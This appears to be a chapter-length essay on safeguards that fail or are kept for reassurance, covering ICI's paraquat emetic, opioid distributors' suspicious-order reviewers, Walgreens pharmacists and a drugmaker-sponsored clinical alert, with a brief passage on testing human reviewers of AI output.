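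The interviewees held "very strong views" that BAT, their employer, and the rest of the industry had been at fault for letting critics frame the debate. They wanted BAT to repackage its charitable work and improve its reputation, and the company made this advice part of the strategy of a new corporate affairs department. Both BAT and Philip Morris listened to their staff, at least when the proposals left the business intact, but Philip Morris did not act on suggestions that might have reduced sales.

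Outside work, some BAT staff had been blamed by the friends and relatives of smokers who had died. A few were unapologetic and pointed to the time and effort they put into their jobs. Most wanted BAT to do more to manage its reputation, partly so that they would have something to say when this happened. But Research International was asking about communications, so anyone with private doubts about selling cigarettes had little reason to mention them.

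## Paraquat: a safety feature the maker's own scientists doubted

Paraquat is a fast-acting weedkiller that Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British company, began selling as Gramoxone in 1962. It is extremely poisonous when swallowed and has no antidote. In the late 1970s ICI started adding an emetic, a drug that causes vomiting, and presented it to regulators as protection for people who swallowed the product. Some of ICI's own scientists had doubted the idea for years, and others doubted it afterwards.

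Philip Morris closed DeNoble's laboratory and threatened him when he spoke. ICI let its doubters write memos, and some of their managers agreed, yet the amount of emetic in standard Gramoxone stayed the same for more than forty years.

Most of the documents came out through discovery in US lawsuits by farmers who blame paraquat for their Parkinson's disease, a link the company disputes. The Intercept's *The Paraquat Poisoning Problem* (2021) and Public Eye's *The Paraquat Papers* use these documents to reconstruct the history. Public Eye is a Swiss nonprofit that worked with an affiliate of Greenpeace, so its choice of quotations calls for some caution. However, anyone can read several of the main memos in full.

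### A drug that ICI's experts had turned down

An ICI scientist suggested adding an emetic to paraquat in 1968, and the company initially decided against it, partly because of the cost. That year A.A.B. Swan, who ran ICI's industrial hygiene laboratory, argued against any emetic that acts on the brain, because the body has to absorb such a drug from the gut before it can work. Swan estimated this would take 30 minutes or more, long enough for the body to absorb a dangerous amount of paraquat too.

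In 1971 a colleague of Swan's asked P.F.C. Bayliss, in the pharmaceuticals division, about a compound later called PP796. ICI had tried it as an asthma drug, and it had made some volunteers sick. Bayliss, who wrote up those trials, replied that it had no "clearly defined emetic dose", so only a very high dose would reliably make everyone vomit. Vomiting also usually began after 15 minutes, by which time he imagined the person would have absorbed more than a toxic dose of paraquat.

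Fletcher (1972), in *Paraquat*, told ICI colleagues that emetics would be "very expensive and of marginal use", and that Bayliss agreed they were unlikely to help. He preferred colors, smells and other ways to deter people from drinking the product. Even if these were not very effective, he wrote, "we would be seen to be trying". He was referring to these deterrents rather than the emetic, but he gave a reason to adopt a safeguard whether or not it works.

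The pressure on ICI grew. In 1973 the head of Britain's poisons service told the company about six recorded deaths the year before, including those of two children, and pleaded for "something to be done in a hurry". In 1975 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published rules that could have led to a ban. In January 1976 ICI asked Michael Rose, a toxicologist, to look into an emetic. His working party chose PP796 from a list of four at its first meeting. The other three were well-known emetics, but ICI already had a good deal of data on PP796 and could patent its use in paraquat.

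### Five milligrams

Rose (1976), in *The Concentration of PP 796 Required to Produce Emesis in Experimental Animals*, recommended putting 5 milligrams of PP796 into the smallest amount of Gramoxone that ICI thought could kill an adult. He estimated that this dose would make most people vomit within an hour. For a 70-kilogram adult, it is about 0.07 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. In the animal tests he listed, a dose seven times as high made three of eight dogs, three of eight pigs and four of five monkeys vomit. His recommendation therefore depended on people being much more sensitive to the drug than animals.

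The main evidence that they were came from Bayliss's trial of 12 healthy volunteers, two of whom vomited.

| Dose of PP796 | Vomited in the volunteer trial | Figure in Rose's table |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 mg | 0 of 1 | not listed |
| 0.5 mg | 0 of 1 | not listed |
| 1 mg | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| 2 mg | 0 of 3 | 4 of 37, using trials in patients |
| 3 mg | 0 of 2 | not listed |
| 4 mg | 1 of 2, after 30 minutes | 1 of 2 |
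| 8 mg | 1 of 1, after 2 hours | 1 of 1 |

Five milligrams falls between the doses in the last two rows of the table, so the recommendation rested largely on results from three people. One of the two who vomited took two hours to do so, and Rose's own limit was one hour.

Rose had arguments for going beyond these numbers. The volunteers had taken tablets, and he expected the body to absorb the drug faster from a liquid. Most people who swallowed Gramoxone also took more than the minimum, so they would get more of the emetic. He called the human data limited.

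R. Cavalli, a toxicologist at Chevron Chemical Company, which sold paraquat in the United States, saw the problem within months. ICI had told Chevron that the dose would make 80 percent of people vomit within 15 minutes. Cavalli reviewed the trial data and wrote that "as far as I can tell, no one has vomited within 15 minutes". Rose admitted that the clinical data were "certainly weak", but said that a new trial on volunteers would be unethical. ICI lowered its estimate to 70 percent within an hour, and then to "the majority" within an hour, but kept the dose at 5 milligrams throughout.

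Little of this uncertainty reached the regulator. In its 1977 application, Chevron told the EPA that human trials, supported by animal data, "demonstrate" that 5 milligrams would make most people vomit. ICI's directors had received a paper calling the new formulation "a major advance" and proposing that subsidiaries ask governments to allow only paraquat containing the emetic. Because ICI held the patent, such a rule would also keep out competitors.

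### What ICI learned once it was on sale

When Western Samoa proposed to ban paraquat in 1977, ICI got the ban lifted by promising that all future shipments would contain the emetic PP796.

By August 1981 ICI had followed poisonings in Britain and Japan for more than a year. Peter Slade, one of its scientists, reported that PP796 did make people vomit but that there was "no statistical evidence" of fewer deaths. At best, it had saved a few people. In the same memo, he noted that the emetic had probably prevented a ban on paraquat in France and Venezuela. He warned colleagues not to mislead regulators into thinking PP796 would "solve" the problem.

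In 1982 the EPA approved the emetic and decided not to put paraquat through the special review, citing the emetic as one reason. That same year T.B. Hart, who oversaw ICI's survey of British poisonings, found "very little evidence" that the emetic had changed the death rate.

ICI had other ways to make paraquat less deadly. In the British survey, 78 percent of people poisoned with Gramoxone died, compared with 16 percent of those poisoned with the company's weak paraquat granules. But according to a 1987 strategy document reproduced by Public Eye, selling granules or a heavily diluted liquid worldwide would "destroy Group profit from paraquat". ICI kept such products "on the shelf" for countries that threatened restrictions. The emetic became part of its case for leaving the rest of the product unchanged. ICI believed that the dye, the smell and the emetic had met its duty to prevent accidents,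 and it considered most deaths to be suicides, a social problem outside its responsibility.

### Heylings's objections

Jon Heylings joined ICI's toxicology laboratory in 1986 to work on safer formulations. He noticed that the experimental mixtures contained far more emetic than the product on sale, and went to the archives to find out why.

In *Emetic Concentration in Paraquat Formulations*, Heylings (1990) told his manager, Lewis Smith, that by his calculation a minimal lethal dose of Gramoxone contained 0.05 milligrams of emetic per kilogram of body weight, while animals needed 0.5. He recommended a tenfold increase. That September, in *Human Data with the Paraquat Emetic (PP796)*, Heylings (1990) compared Rose's table with the full trial results and called the table "very misleading". Rose had left out the two people who took 3 milligrams, replaced the three volunteers who took 2 milligrams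 with a group in which some people vomited, and ignored the two-hour delay at the top dose.

The first complaint is slightly too strong, because Rose's revised report does mention the people on 3 milligrams in its text, although the table omits them. The report does not mention the two-hour delay at all. Heylings also revised his own figure after newer dog studies suggested that about 0.2 milligrams per kilogram would cause vomiting within half an hour. By September he was asking for at least three times the existing amount.

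Smith had already written in 1984 that ICI needed an emetic that worked within five minutes, which PP796 did not do, and he had later recommended a fivefold increase. He replied to Heylings that there had probably been "some misunderstanding or confusion" in 1976 and that an increase of three to five times "ought to be evaluated". But he did not intend to look further into where the original figure came from.

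Heylings had the information and knew how to interpret it, and his career did not suffer, since he stayed for another 18 years. But neither he nor Smith could change the product. The commercial side of the business worried about the price. In April 1990, a manager calculated that one of Heylings's mixtures would raise the cost of the emetic from 1.5 to 7 pence per liter, and that using it widely would require new factories.

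ICI's pesticide business became Zeneca Agrochemicals in 1993 and part of Syngenta in 2000. In the mid-1990s Zeneca cited Rose's report to European regulators even though Heylings had objected to the draft in detail. In 2003 Syngenta persuaded the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which sets international pesticide standards, to name PP796, at the original concentration, as the only compound that met its requirements. That May a Syngenta manager worried that a competitor's interest in PP796 might "trigger increased scrutiny" of how much the company used.

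Heylings's work did lead to a safer product, Gramoxone Inteon, which had three times as much emetic, a laxative and an ingredient that formed a gel in the stomach. *Improvement in Survival after Paraquat Ingestion Following Introduction of a New Formulation*, a Syngenta-funded study of 586 patients in Sri Lanka, reported that the share alive after three months rose from 27.1 to 36.7 percent. Syngenta ended the project in 2008.

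Ten years later Heylings, by then a professor at Keele University, read about a 15-month-old boy in the United States who had died after drinking paraquat from a sports drink bottle. He contacted Syngenta, now alleging that Rose had fabricated the case for 5 milligrams. After several meetings the company rejected this in writing. He then went to the EPA and the FAO. The EPA promised to put his account in its public file but didn't, and blamed staff changes. The FAO held a special session on its standard. By the time he told his story to journalists in 2021, he had also agreed to testify as an expert for the farmers suing Syngenta.

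### Syngenta's answer

Syngenta (2019) told Heylings that Rose had openly presented his figure as an estimate from limited data and had no motive to invent anything. Nobody had alleged fabrication before 2018. Rose might have omitted the 3-milligram group because he wanted doses that roughly doubled at each step. He has died and cannot explain his choice, but the documents are better evidence that he presented data selectively than that he fabricated it. Still, the company's own statistician concluded that the trial data were "incapable of supporting a confident conclusion" about the right amount.

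In Syngenta's view, this no longer mattered because later evidence from real poisonings had replaced Rose's estimate. A 1987 paper by two British poisons experts reported that 65 percent of people who swallowed paraquat with the emetic vomited within 30 minutes. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the figures came from ICI's British survey, and Public Eye found that most people in the survey who had taken the emetic had swallowed low-strength granules, which contained more emetic relative to paraquat.

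The company's medical argument is better. Since the 1980s, doctors have become wary of making poisoned patients vomit. Vomit can enter the lungs, which paraquat already attacks, and the liquid can injure the throat as it comes back up. Repeated vomiting may also delay treatment with charcoal. Syngenta added that diluting the product would put more containers on farms, and that Japan still reported an 80 percent death rate with a weak solution and extra emetic. The company preferred to prevent accidents through labels, training and sealed equipment for transferring the liquid.

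These are serious reasons not to add more emetic, but most of them are also reasons not to add any. Syngenta did not explain to Public Eye why it sold a version with about three times the standard amount in the United States but not in India.

### Does it save lives?

The best direct evidence is *Dose ingested, vomiting, and outcome in patients* (2022), which covers 441 people treated in Sri Lanka after swallowing standard Gramoxone-type paraquat. Syngenta partly funded the research. Within 30 minutes, 68.5 percent of the patients vomited, more than the half that the FAO requires. Even in the group that reported swallowing the least, 59 percent did. Heylings had predicted that the emetic would be "completely ineffective" at the lowest lethal dose, so he was probably wrong about the vomiting.

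The researchers found no evidence that vomiting helped, but they had no comparison group without the emetic, so they could not rule out a small benefit. Among people who vomited within half an hour, 82 percent died, compared with 54 percent of the others. Those who vomited early had generally swallowed more, and the researchers regard early vomiting as a sign of heavy exposure, so the difference does not show that vomiting killed them.

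Even people who vomit promptly can die, perhaps because the vomiting still comes too late. In *PQ emetic*, Cook (2016) sent a colleague a company paper describing tests on dogs. The emetic made the dogs vomit sooner, but their exposure to paraquat still rose with the dose because the liquid had already reached the small intestine. Swan had a similar worry in 1968.

National statistics don't settle whether the emetic reduced deaths. Hansard (1985), the record of the British Parliament, lists 46 paraquat deaths in England and Wales in 1978, 24 in 1980 and 35 in 1983. ICI had also introduced a warning smell and a dye, so even a lasting fall in deaths would have been hard to attribute to the emetic.

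Syngenta (2026) announced in March that it would stop making paraquat by the end of June, citing competition from generic producers. Its US sales of Gramoxone are due to end on December 31, according to NC State Extension's *Syngenta to Stop Selling Gramoxone* (2026). It is also withdrawing paraquat from Australia after new regulations there, as reported in SEJ's *Herbicide Paraquat, Banned In 70 Countries, To Be Pulled In Australia* (2026). The company has set aside hundreds of millions to settle the US lawsuits, but Chandrasekhar (2026), in *Syngenta’s efforts to settle US herbicide litigation rejected by hundreds of plaintiffs*, reports that many claimants refuse to settle. More than 750 companies hold registrations to sell paraquat, so what an emetic can do will still matter after Syngenta stops selling it.

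### Recognizing a safeguard kept for reassurance

The FAO's standard measures only whether people vomit, so standard paraquat met it in Sri Lanka even though about three-quarters of the patients died. Regulators could therefore cite a requirement, and the company could cite its compliance. Most of the people who knew how little this meant for survival were toxicologists writing confidential memos.

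The same substitution is easy to make when people approve an AI system's output. A firm can easily count the reviews and report that a person checked every output. To learn whether the reviewers prevent harm, it would have to slip known bad cases into their queue, count how many they stop, and compare the results with what happens when nobody reviews. A low rejection rate alone would not show that the review is ineffective, since the system may make few mistakes.

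If the reviewers miss most of the planted cases, the step might still be worth keeping, just as Slade thought the emetic might save a few lives. But it has become a safeguard kept for reassurance if managers know the result and still tell regulators, customers or their own staff that the system needs no tighter limits because humans approve its actions. Internal emails and regulatory filings could show this, as they did at ICI. The firm's response to an employee who asks for the test could also show it. Smith was willing to study a better emetic, but nobody at ICI granted Heylings the independent review he wanted of the one already on sale.

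## Opioid orders: reviewers who were appointed to stop suspicious sales

DeNoble and Heylings could warn their employers, but stopping sales was not their job. Companies in the American prescription opioid trade appointed reviewers to stop suspicious sales. Opioids such as oxycodone and hydrocodone relieve severe pain, but they are addictive and an overdose can kill, so federal law requires the companies that supply them to look for suspicious orders. Chiu, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Retail chain pharmacy opioid dispensing practices from 1997 to 2020*, attribute 263,000 American deaths between 1999 and 2020 to prescription opioids.

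The records help show whether people whom a company pays to look for harm act as a check on it, a question the Fleet Farm sales left open.

### Two duties to refuse

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 restricts the opioid trade to manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies and doctors who register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). All of them must guard against diversion, the transfer of legal drugs to illicit use. The DEA can't watch all registrants closely, so the law also relies on registrants to police themselves.

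Distributors, the wholesalers that supply pharmacies, must run a system for finding suspicious orders. Under federal rules, these include orders that are unusually large, unusually frequent or substantially different from a normal pattern, and other warning signs can count too. Distributors must report suspicious orders to the DEA, and in 2007 the agency made clear that they must not ship them either. They may release an order only if they investigate and find that diversion is unlikely. A federal appeals court held in *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation* (Keenan, 2025) that distributors owe this duty for every order.

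Pharmacists have a separate duty to fill an opioid prescription only if a doctor wrote it for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of practice. They must look into red flags, such as patients who travel hundreds of miles, pay cash or want early refills. In August 2026, Walmart agreed to pay $50 million over allegations that its pharmacies had filled thousands of invalid prescriptions, according to the DEA's *Walmart Agrees to Pay $50 Million for Illegally Filling Unlawful Opioid Prescriptions* (2026).

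The two checks should complement each other. A pharmacist can see the patient and the prescription, while a distributor's reviewer can see how much the pharmacy buys compared with other pharmacies.

### One order, from threshold to release

In December 2022 the government sued AmerisourceBergen, one of three distributors that together hold about 90 percent of the US opioid market. The complaint, *United States of America v. AmerisourceBergen Corporation* (2022), quotes reviewers' notes on individual orders, so we can follow one order through the system. It gives only the government's side, and the Justice Department acknowledged when it announced the suit that it would have to prove its claims at any trial.

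Around September 28, 2017, a hospital pharmacy in Chicago ordered a cough syrup containing promethazine and the opioid codeine.

| Stage | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | New customers were supposed to fill in a questionnaire about their business, which sales staff usually collected | A compliance director |
| Threshold | Software calculated normal purchases for each customer and type of drug | Managers chose the formula, and compliance staff could raise a limit on request |
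| Flag | The order exceeded one limit by more than 260 percent and another by more than 1,000 percent, so the system held it | Software |
| Investigation | Company policy required a check of the questionnaire and further inquiries, but the reviewer recorded no explanation from the customer | A reviewer |
| Release or report | The reviewer shipped the order without reporting it, as "Within acceptable range of customers established order pattern" | The same reviewer |

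Nearly a year later, after more than a dozen further flagged orders of the syrup, another employee realized that someone was diverting it from the hospital pharmacy. The reviewer had released the order against the software's warning, so automation bias can't explain the decision. Choosing a reason from a menu was probably the quickest way to clear the order.

In January 2018, the same pharmacy placed another order, for 5,760 doses of the syrup, that never reached a reviewer. It exceeded the limit based on similar customers by more than 500 percent, but AmerisourceBergen had redesigned its software to hold an order only if it broke two of three limits. A consulting firm had also considered a simple test for unusually frequent orders, but AmerisourceBergen left it out.

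The old system had flagged less than 1 percent of orders, and the new one flagged 0.29 percent in 2017. AmerisourceBergen's reports to the DEA fell much further, from more than 35,000 in each of 2013 and 2014 to fewer than 350 in 2017. That year its two main competitors filed about 200,000 and 40,000 reports.

When a stricter filter helps by removing false alarms, the remaining flags should be more serious, and reviewers should report a larger share of them. At AmerisourceBergen, the share of orders flagged fell by at most about 70 percent while reports fell by about 99 percent, so reviewers must have been reporting a much smaller share of the flagged orders. According to the Justice Department, the vice president in charge of diversion control welcomed the drop in flags.

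### Forty-five seconds

Unlike Heylings, AmerisourceBergen's reviewers had the formal power to reject an order themselves, but they had very little time to decide whether to use it.

The Justice Department alleges that for much of the period after 2014 the company had only five or six dedicated reviewers, who spent part of each day on flagged orders. One of them reviewed about 43,200 orders in 2014, regularly 240 in a day. According to his performance evaluation, this took less than half of his working time, which in an eight-hour day means less than a minute per order. He admitted that he often took about 45 seconds to decide not to report an order. In February 2015 a colleague took two minutes and 45 seconds to clear numerous pharmacies' opioid orders, which totaled 59,000 doses.

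Spending fifteen minutes on each of those 43,200 orders would have taken 10,800 hours, a year of full-time work for five or six people. The whole team was about that size, and these orders were only one man's share of the queue. AmerisourceBergen could have afforded more people. In 2014 it spent more on taxis than the roughly $4 million it budgeted for its entire compliance department.

Reviewers also lacked information. An internal audit in 2016 found that the department was missing the required questionnaires or related checks for thousands of customers. Reviewers generally couldn't see what a pharmacy was buying from the company's other subsidiaries. Until late 2017, warehouse employees with minimal training could release drugs that the company classed as low or medium risk, including fentanyl, an extremely strong opioid.

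The reviewers' notes suggest that they investigated little. In tens of thousands of cases, the only reason they recorded for releasing an order was that the drug was not prone to diversion or abuse, even when the drug was fentanyl. In more than 100,000 others, the only reason was that the order was typical, although the software flagged only atypical orders. Some of these orders were surely legitimate, since a pharmacy that serves a cancer clinic may need far more opioids than its neighbors, but a reviewer who had found such an explanation could have recorded it.

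### Pharmacies that the staff did notice

An AmerisourceBergen compliance employee closely studied a pharmacy in Lakewood, Colorado, so lack of time can't explain what happened there. She noted that the pharmacy was buying more oxycodone than large, nationally known hospitals and that the company had raised the pharmacy's limits to allow this. She picked out eleven of its patients and wondered whether they were addicted. At least two of them later died of overdoses shortly after filling prescriptions there.

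The two managers responsible for diversion control received her analysis, and the department sent an outside auditor to the pharmacy in April 2015. The auditor called senior managers to say that the pharmacy was a mess and its pharmacist would fill anything. In June the department wrote to tell the pharmacy that it would suspend all sales of controlled drugs.

The pharmacy sent letters from doctors who asked AmerisourceBergen to keep supplying it, and the department backed down. One of those doctors later went to prison over a pharmaceutical kickback scheme. AmerisourceBergen received more than 10,000 further orders for controlled drugs from the pharmacy and reported none of them as suspicious.

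This review worked until the last step. The employee found the problem, an outsider confirmed it and the people with authority decided to stop. Then they accepted the customer's explanation, which came from doctors who may have had their own reasons to want the pills to keep coming. The company also had a financial reason to keep selling. According to the Justice Department, it made large margins on the controlled drugs it sold to the pharmacy from 2013 to 2020 while losing money on everything else it sold there.

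A refusal that stays private can also fail to protect anyone. A mail-order pharmacy in Fort Lee, New Jersey, applied to an AmerisourceBergen subsidiary the day after another distributor widened an investigation into the pharmacy's orders. That distributor stopped supplying the pharmacy in February 2016, but by then AmerisourceBergen had rushed the application through and begun deliveries. The director's approval email read "Approved. Thx." The following year, a reviewer in California noticed the pharmacy's growing oxycodone orders but hesitated to report them, partly because she found it hard to "know the customers" on the East Coast. In 2022 the pharmacy pleaded guilty to conspiring to sell opioids illegally.

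Reporting to the DEA is partly meant to deal with customers like this. Each distributor sees only its own sales, while the agency can combine reports from all of them.

### What Walgreens pharmacists saw

Walgreens ran pharmacies and also supplied them from its own warehouses, so one company was responsible for both checks. Chiu and colleagues studied 630 documents (46,345 pages) from lawsuits in Florida, Ohio and San Francisco. Four pharmacy students read the documents, and at least two judged each one. Only 21 documents directly concerned how the company dispensed opioids.

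Between 2010 and 2018, calls to an employee hotline reported that managers objected when pharmacists refused opioid prescriptions, particularly after customers complained, and treated refusal as bad service. In 2010, a pharmacist worried about losing her license asked her district supervisor how to handle such prescriptions. The supervisor replied, "you are a pharmacist not the C2 police", referring to Schedule II, the legal category for medical drugs with the highest risk of abuse. The supervisor also told her to use her professional judgment, which would have been reasonable advice if managers had respected pharmacists' decisions to refuse.

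Pharmacists had targets for how quickly they prepared prescriptions. In 2017 one in Chicago reported being criticized as slow despite catching the most errors. Pharmacy managers' bonuses depended on the number of prescriptions sold. In 2010 Walgreens' head office noticed that some Florida stores were selling relatively little oxycodone and asked, "Are we turning away good customers?" In 2013 the company agreed with the DEA to leave controlled drugs out of its bonus calculations. A year later, a pharmacist in Orlando still complained of pressure to fill more opioid prescriptions and thought managers' pay was the reason. Chiu and colleagues suggest that low staffing may have added to the pressure.

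Purdue, the maker of OxyContin, helped train the people who were supposed to refuse suspicious prescriptions. Between 1997 and 2001 it sponsored courses for Walgreens pharmacists, including one called "should I dispense this?" In a 2001 email, someone at Purdue wrote that "the last thing we need is a retail pharmacist refusing to fill" a prescription that a sales representative had worked to generate.

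In January 2011, staff at the company's warehouse in Jupiter, Florida, also discussed whether orders from several stores could be valid. A store in Port Richey had averaged 362 bottles of strong oxycodone tablets a week and went on to receive 1.4 million doses that year. In August, the company's loss prevention staff tried to limit a store in Hudson to 100 bottles per order, but from September to December the warehouse sent it five orders of 113 to 331 bottles.

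The police chief of Oviedo, Florida, wrote 16 letters to Walgreens pharmacists and executives, including the chief executive, about more than 120 arrests linked to oxycodone. Over five months, one Oviedo store's monthly oxycodone orders rose from 75,300 to 145,300 doses. The average American pharmacy bought about 73,000 in all of 2011. In 2012 the DEA suspended the registration of Walgreens' Jupiter warehouse, calling it an "imminent danger".

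The study can't establish how common these conflicts were across Walgreens, because lawyers chose the documents and hotline reports give only one side of a dispute. The warehouse figures are stronger evidence, showing that specific warnings reached the company and large shipments continued anyway. They also illustrate a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several checks at once. Pharmacists and warehouse staff were supposed to catch each other's mistakes, but both worked for a company that wanted to sell more.

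### The companies' defenses

Distributors argue, largely correctly, that they delivered legal drugs that licensed doctors had prescribed. The West Virginia trial court found that doctors' prescribing, most of it in good faith, drove much of the rise in supply, and that distributors had played no part in the change in medical opinion behind it. Software also prompted some doctors to prescribe. But distributors have a duty to stop suspicious orders because some doctors are careless or corrupt. In Cabell County, West Virginia, two doctors together prescribed more than 24 million doses before losing their licenses. Keenan notes that distributors had access to data that would have revealed such outliers, and that a pharmacy had emailed AmerisourceBergen a list naming both doctors.

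The companies also point to their regulator, the DEA, which sets annual quotas for how much oxycodone and similar drugs manufacturers may produce and so had approved the total supply. But a national quota can't show whether one Florida store needs 145,300 doses in a month. The DEA had also seen the distributors' monitoring programs without objecting to their design, though it did object to how they worked in practice. It suspended AmerisourceBergen's Orlando warehouse in 2007 and later reprimanded McKesson, another of the big three, which then reported more orders.

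With doctors, pharmacists, distributors and the DEA all responsible for stopping misuse, each could expect someone else to do it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have tested it in experiments. Companies could also encourage it. *Understanding pharmaceutical industry coalitions* (Tavares, Wakefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how the manufacturer Mallinckrodt set up an alliance in 2014 to spread the message that patients and health workers were responsible for misuse. The government believed that Mallinckrodt had filled nearly 44,000 suspicious orders.

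The companies' third defense, that refusing orders harms patients in pain, has the best evidence, though much of it comes from the years after the lawsuits.

### The West Virginia case

Cabell County and its main city, Huntington, sued AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health and McKesson in 2017. Between 2006 and 2014, distributors had shipped 122 doses there for every resident. The local governments called the result a public nuisance, the legal term for an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as public health.

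Judge David Faber heard 70 witnesses and ruled for the companies in 2022. He found, mainly from the testimony of the companies' employees, that they had blocked every suspicious order they identified, but a company can do that while identifying very few. AmerisourceBergen's records show that between 2007 and 2011 one Cabell County pharmacy placed 775 orders that exceeded its limit, and the company reported 16 of them.

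The records also show that all three distributors often avoided flags by raising a pharmacy's limit when its orders came close to it. An AmerisourceBergen employee warned customers near their limits so that they could ask for an increase and avoid "a bunch of orders" going to the DEA. Some McKesson staff described increases as "almost automatic", though others said they had followed proper procedures. The company had tightened its process by 2013. No DEA rule explicitly prohibited raising the limits.

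In October 2025 the appeals court threw out Faber's judgment. He had asked only whether the distributors supplied pharmacies that were essentially part of the illegal market. Keenan held that the distributors had to examine individual orders, because much of the damage is already done by the time a pharmacy has become that corrupt. The court sent the case back to Faber without finding the distributors liable.

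In November 2026 the judge again ruled for the distributors, finding that the county and city had not proved that the companies' pills created a public nuisance (Beck, 2026, *Cabell lawyers didn’t prove opioid flood was a ‘public nuisance,’ judge rules*).

Courts elsewhere have disagreed about whether nuisance law covers opioids. Oklahoma's highest court rejected the idea in 2021 in a case against the manufacturer Johnson & Johnson, and Ohio's found in 2024 that a state law barred such claims. But a federal judge in San Francisco held Walgreens liable in 2022 for contributing substantially to the city's opioid epidemic. Most of the more than 80 opioid suits in West Virginia's state courts ended in settlements, which leave the facts undecided.

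Faber's rulings are a victory for the distributors, but they don't settle whether the reviewers did their job. To win a nuisance case, a plaintiff has to show that the companies caused the harm, even though doctors, pharmacists and drug dealers all acted in between. The federal suit against AmerisourceBergen is about the narrower question of whether the company failed to report particular orders that it should have reported.

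### When the check blocks treatment

The lawsuits changed the risks that reviewers and their employers faced. In a 2021 settlement covering most states, the largest distributors agreed to set limits for each pharmacy, report orders that exceed them and keep the limits secret from the pharmacy. Secrecy makes sense given the warnings AmerisourceBergen gave its customers, but an honest pharmacist can't plan around a secret limit or easily challenge it.

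These limits also apply to buprenorphine, a mild opioid used to treat opioid addiction. It reduces cravings and withdrawal symptoms, with little risk of overdose. Varisco, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing wholesale distributor barriers to buprenorphine access*, note that drugs of this kind cut patients' risk of death by more than half. Yet only about a quarter of Americans with opioid addiction receive medication for it, and around half of pharmacies don't stock buprenorphine.

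Varisco and colleagues spoke to 46 pharmacists in Texas, California and West Virginia. Distributors' limits came up in every group and interview with little prompting. A West Virginia pharmacist described a store next to an addiction clinic that reached its limit with two weeks of the period left, and "once they were out, they were out". Another pharmacist's store had lost access to all controlled drugs without warning. A Texas pharmacist tried to restrict out-of-town prescriptions to save stock for regular customers, such as people with cancer. Others guessed at the limit, including one who thought controlled drugs could make up no more than 20 percent of prescriptions.

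The interviews show how limits can interrupt treatment, but not how many patients went without it or what happened to them. Stigma and insurance rules also keep pharmacies from stocking buprenorphine, and some pharmacists avoided the drug because DEA inspectors had asked about it.

A large order of buprenorphine may mean that a pharmacy is supplying addicts illegally or that it is the only one nearby willing to treat them. Software that looks only at quantities can't distinguish these cases. A reviewer could find out by calling the pharmacy or the clinic next door, but would need more than 45 seconds and would have to be held as accountable for wrongly refusing an order as for wrongly releasing one. A distributor that ships a suspicious opioid order without reporting it now risks a penalty of up to $109,374. The reporting rule sets no penalty for refusing a legitimate order and doesn't require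 anyone to count the patients who go without medication as a result.

Varisco and colleagues also consulted 22 experts in medicine, pharmacy, drug distribution and policy. Many wanted to exempt buprenorphine from suspicious order monitoring, others preferred more flexible limits for pharmacies that dispense a lot of it for sound clinical reasons, and none wanted to restrict the supply further.

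## Doctors who sign what software proposes

AmerisourceBergen's reviewers never met the patients who would take the pills. A doctor who writes a prescription has the patient in the room, years of training and full authority to refuse, so human oversight ought to work well in medicine. Software now prompts many of the decisions that doctors sign. In lawsuits against American health insurers, patients allege that the doctor's signature has become a formality. In an earlier case, doctors made every decision themselves, but a drug company had paid to influence their choices.

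### An alert with a sponsor

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free software for keeping patient records and made its money from advertisers and drug companies. The software showed clinical decision support alerts, which are messages that suggest a test, a question or a treatment while a doctor has a patient's record open. In January 2020 the company admitted that it had taken a kickback from an opioid maker to build one of these alerts. It accepted as true the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which refers to the opioid maker only as "Pharma Co. X". Reuters, citing unnamed sources, identified Pharma Co. X as Purdue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020).

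When the two companies began talking in 2013, they considered a tool to help doctors judge whether a patient was suitable for long-term opioids, taking into account any history of substance abuse, but they dropped the idea. By March 2015 doctors were prescribing lower doses of the drugmaker's main extended-release opioid, which was a commercial problem for the company. Extended-release opioids act for longer than immediate-release ones and carry a greater risk of overdose and death, and they also earned the company more money.

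Practice Fusion offered an alert aimed at patients who had never taken opioids and at those taking immediate-release opioids. Its director of national accounts predicted that the alert would bring the drugmaker 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra revenue, roughly six to eight times the alert's cost. He told colleagues to leave these figures out of the written proposal and explain them in person. A senior vice president wrote that the goal was "to sell it as a study".

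The March 2016 contract, worth $959,700, stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage use of the drugmaker's own products. But the drugmaker's marketing staff had already been editing the alert. In January, the drugmaker's director of electronic marketing had asked for an item that let doctors tick "Extended Release Opioid initiated". Before any other doctor saw the alert, Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, a doctor who lacked experience in treating pain, had reviewed its design and approved extended-release opioids as a treatment option.

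That same March, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told doctors to prefer non-opioid treatments for chronic pain, to start with immediate-release opioids if they used any, and to prescribe the lowest effective dose. People working on the alert at both companies read this guidance and left it out of the alert.

The alert went live in July 2016 and had three stages:

1. It prompted the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale from zero to ten.
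2. If the patient had scored four or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, it suggested a longer questionnaire about the pain.
3. If the pain scores stayed high, or a patient with chronic pain had completed the questionnaire, it prompted the doctor to choose a follow-up plan from a menu.

The menu had nine options in alphabetical order, including physical therapy, referral to a pain specialist and surgery. The sixth was "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)". The drug's label required doctors to reserve extended-release opioids for severe pain that other treatments could not control, but the menu did not include this restriction.

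By the end of November, the alert had appeared during 21 million visits to 97,000 healthcare providers. It had fired about 230 million times by the time Practice Fusion withdrew it in spring 2019.

### Why free choice did not reveal the bias

A doctor using this menu could choose any of nine treatments or ignore the menu, and so had more control than the driver who can only accept or reject a single route. Opioids are a legitimate treatment for some patients, so any one prescription could look reasonable to the doctor who wrote it and to a colleague who checked it. The bias lay in how often the software drew attention to pain, which treatments it listed and which information about them it left out.

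The expected effect was also far too small for any one doctor to notice. The forecast of 2,777 extra patients across 97,000 providers comes to about one patient for every 35 providers. Even if the forecast was several times too low, a typical doctor would have seen nothing odd in their own practice.

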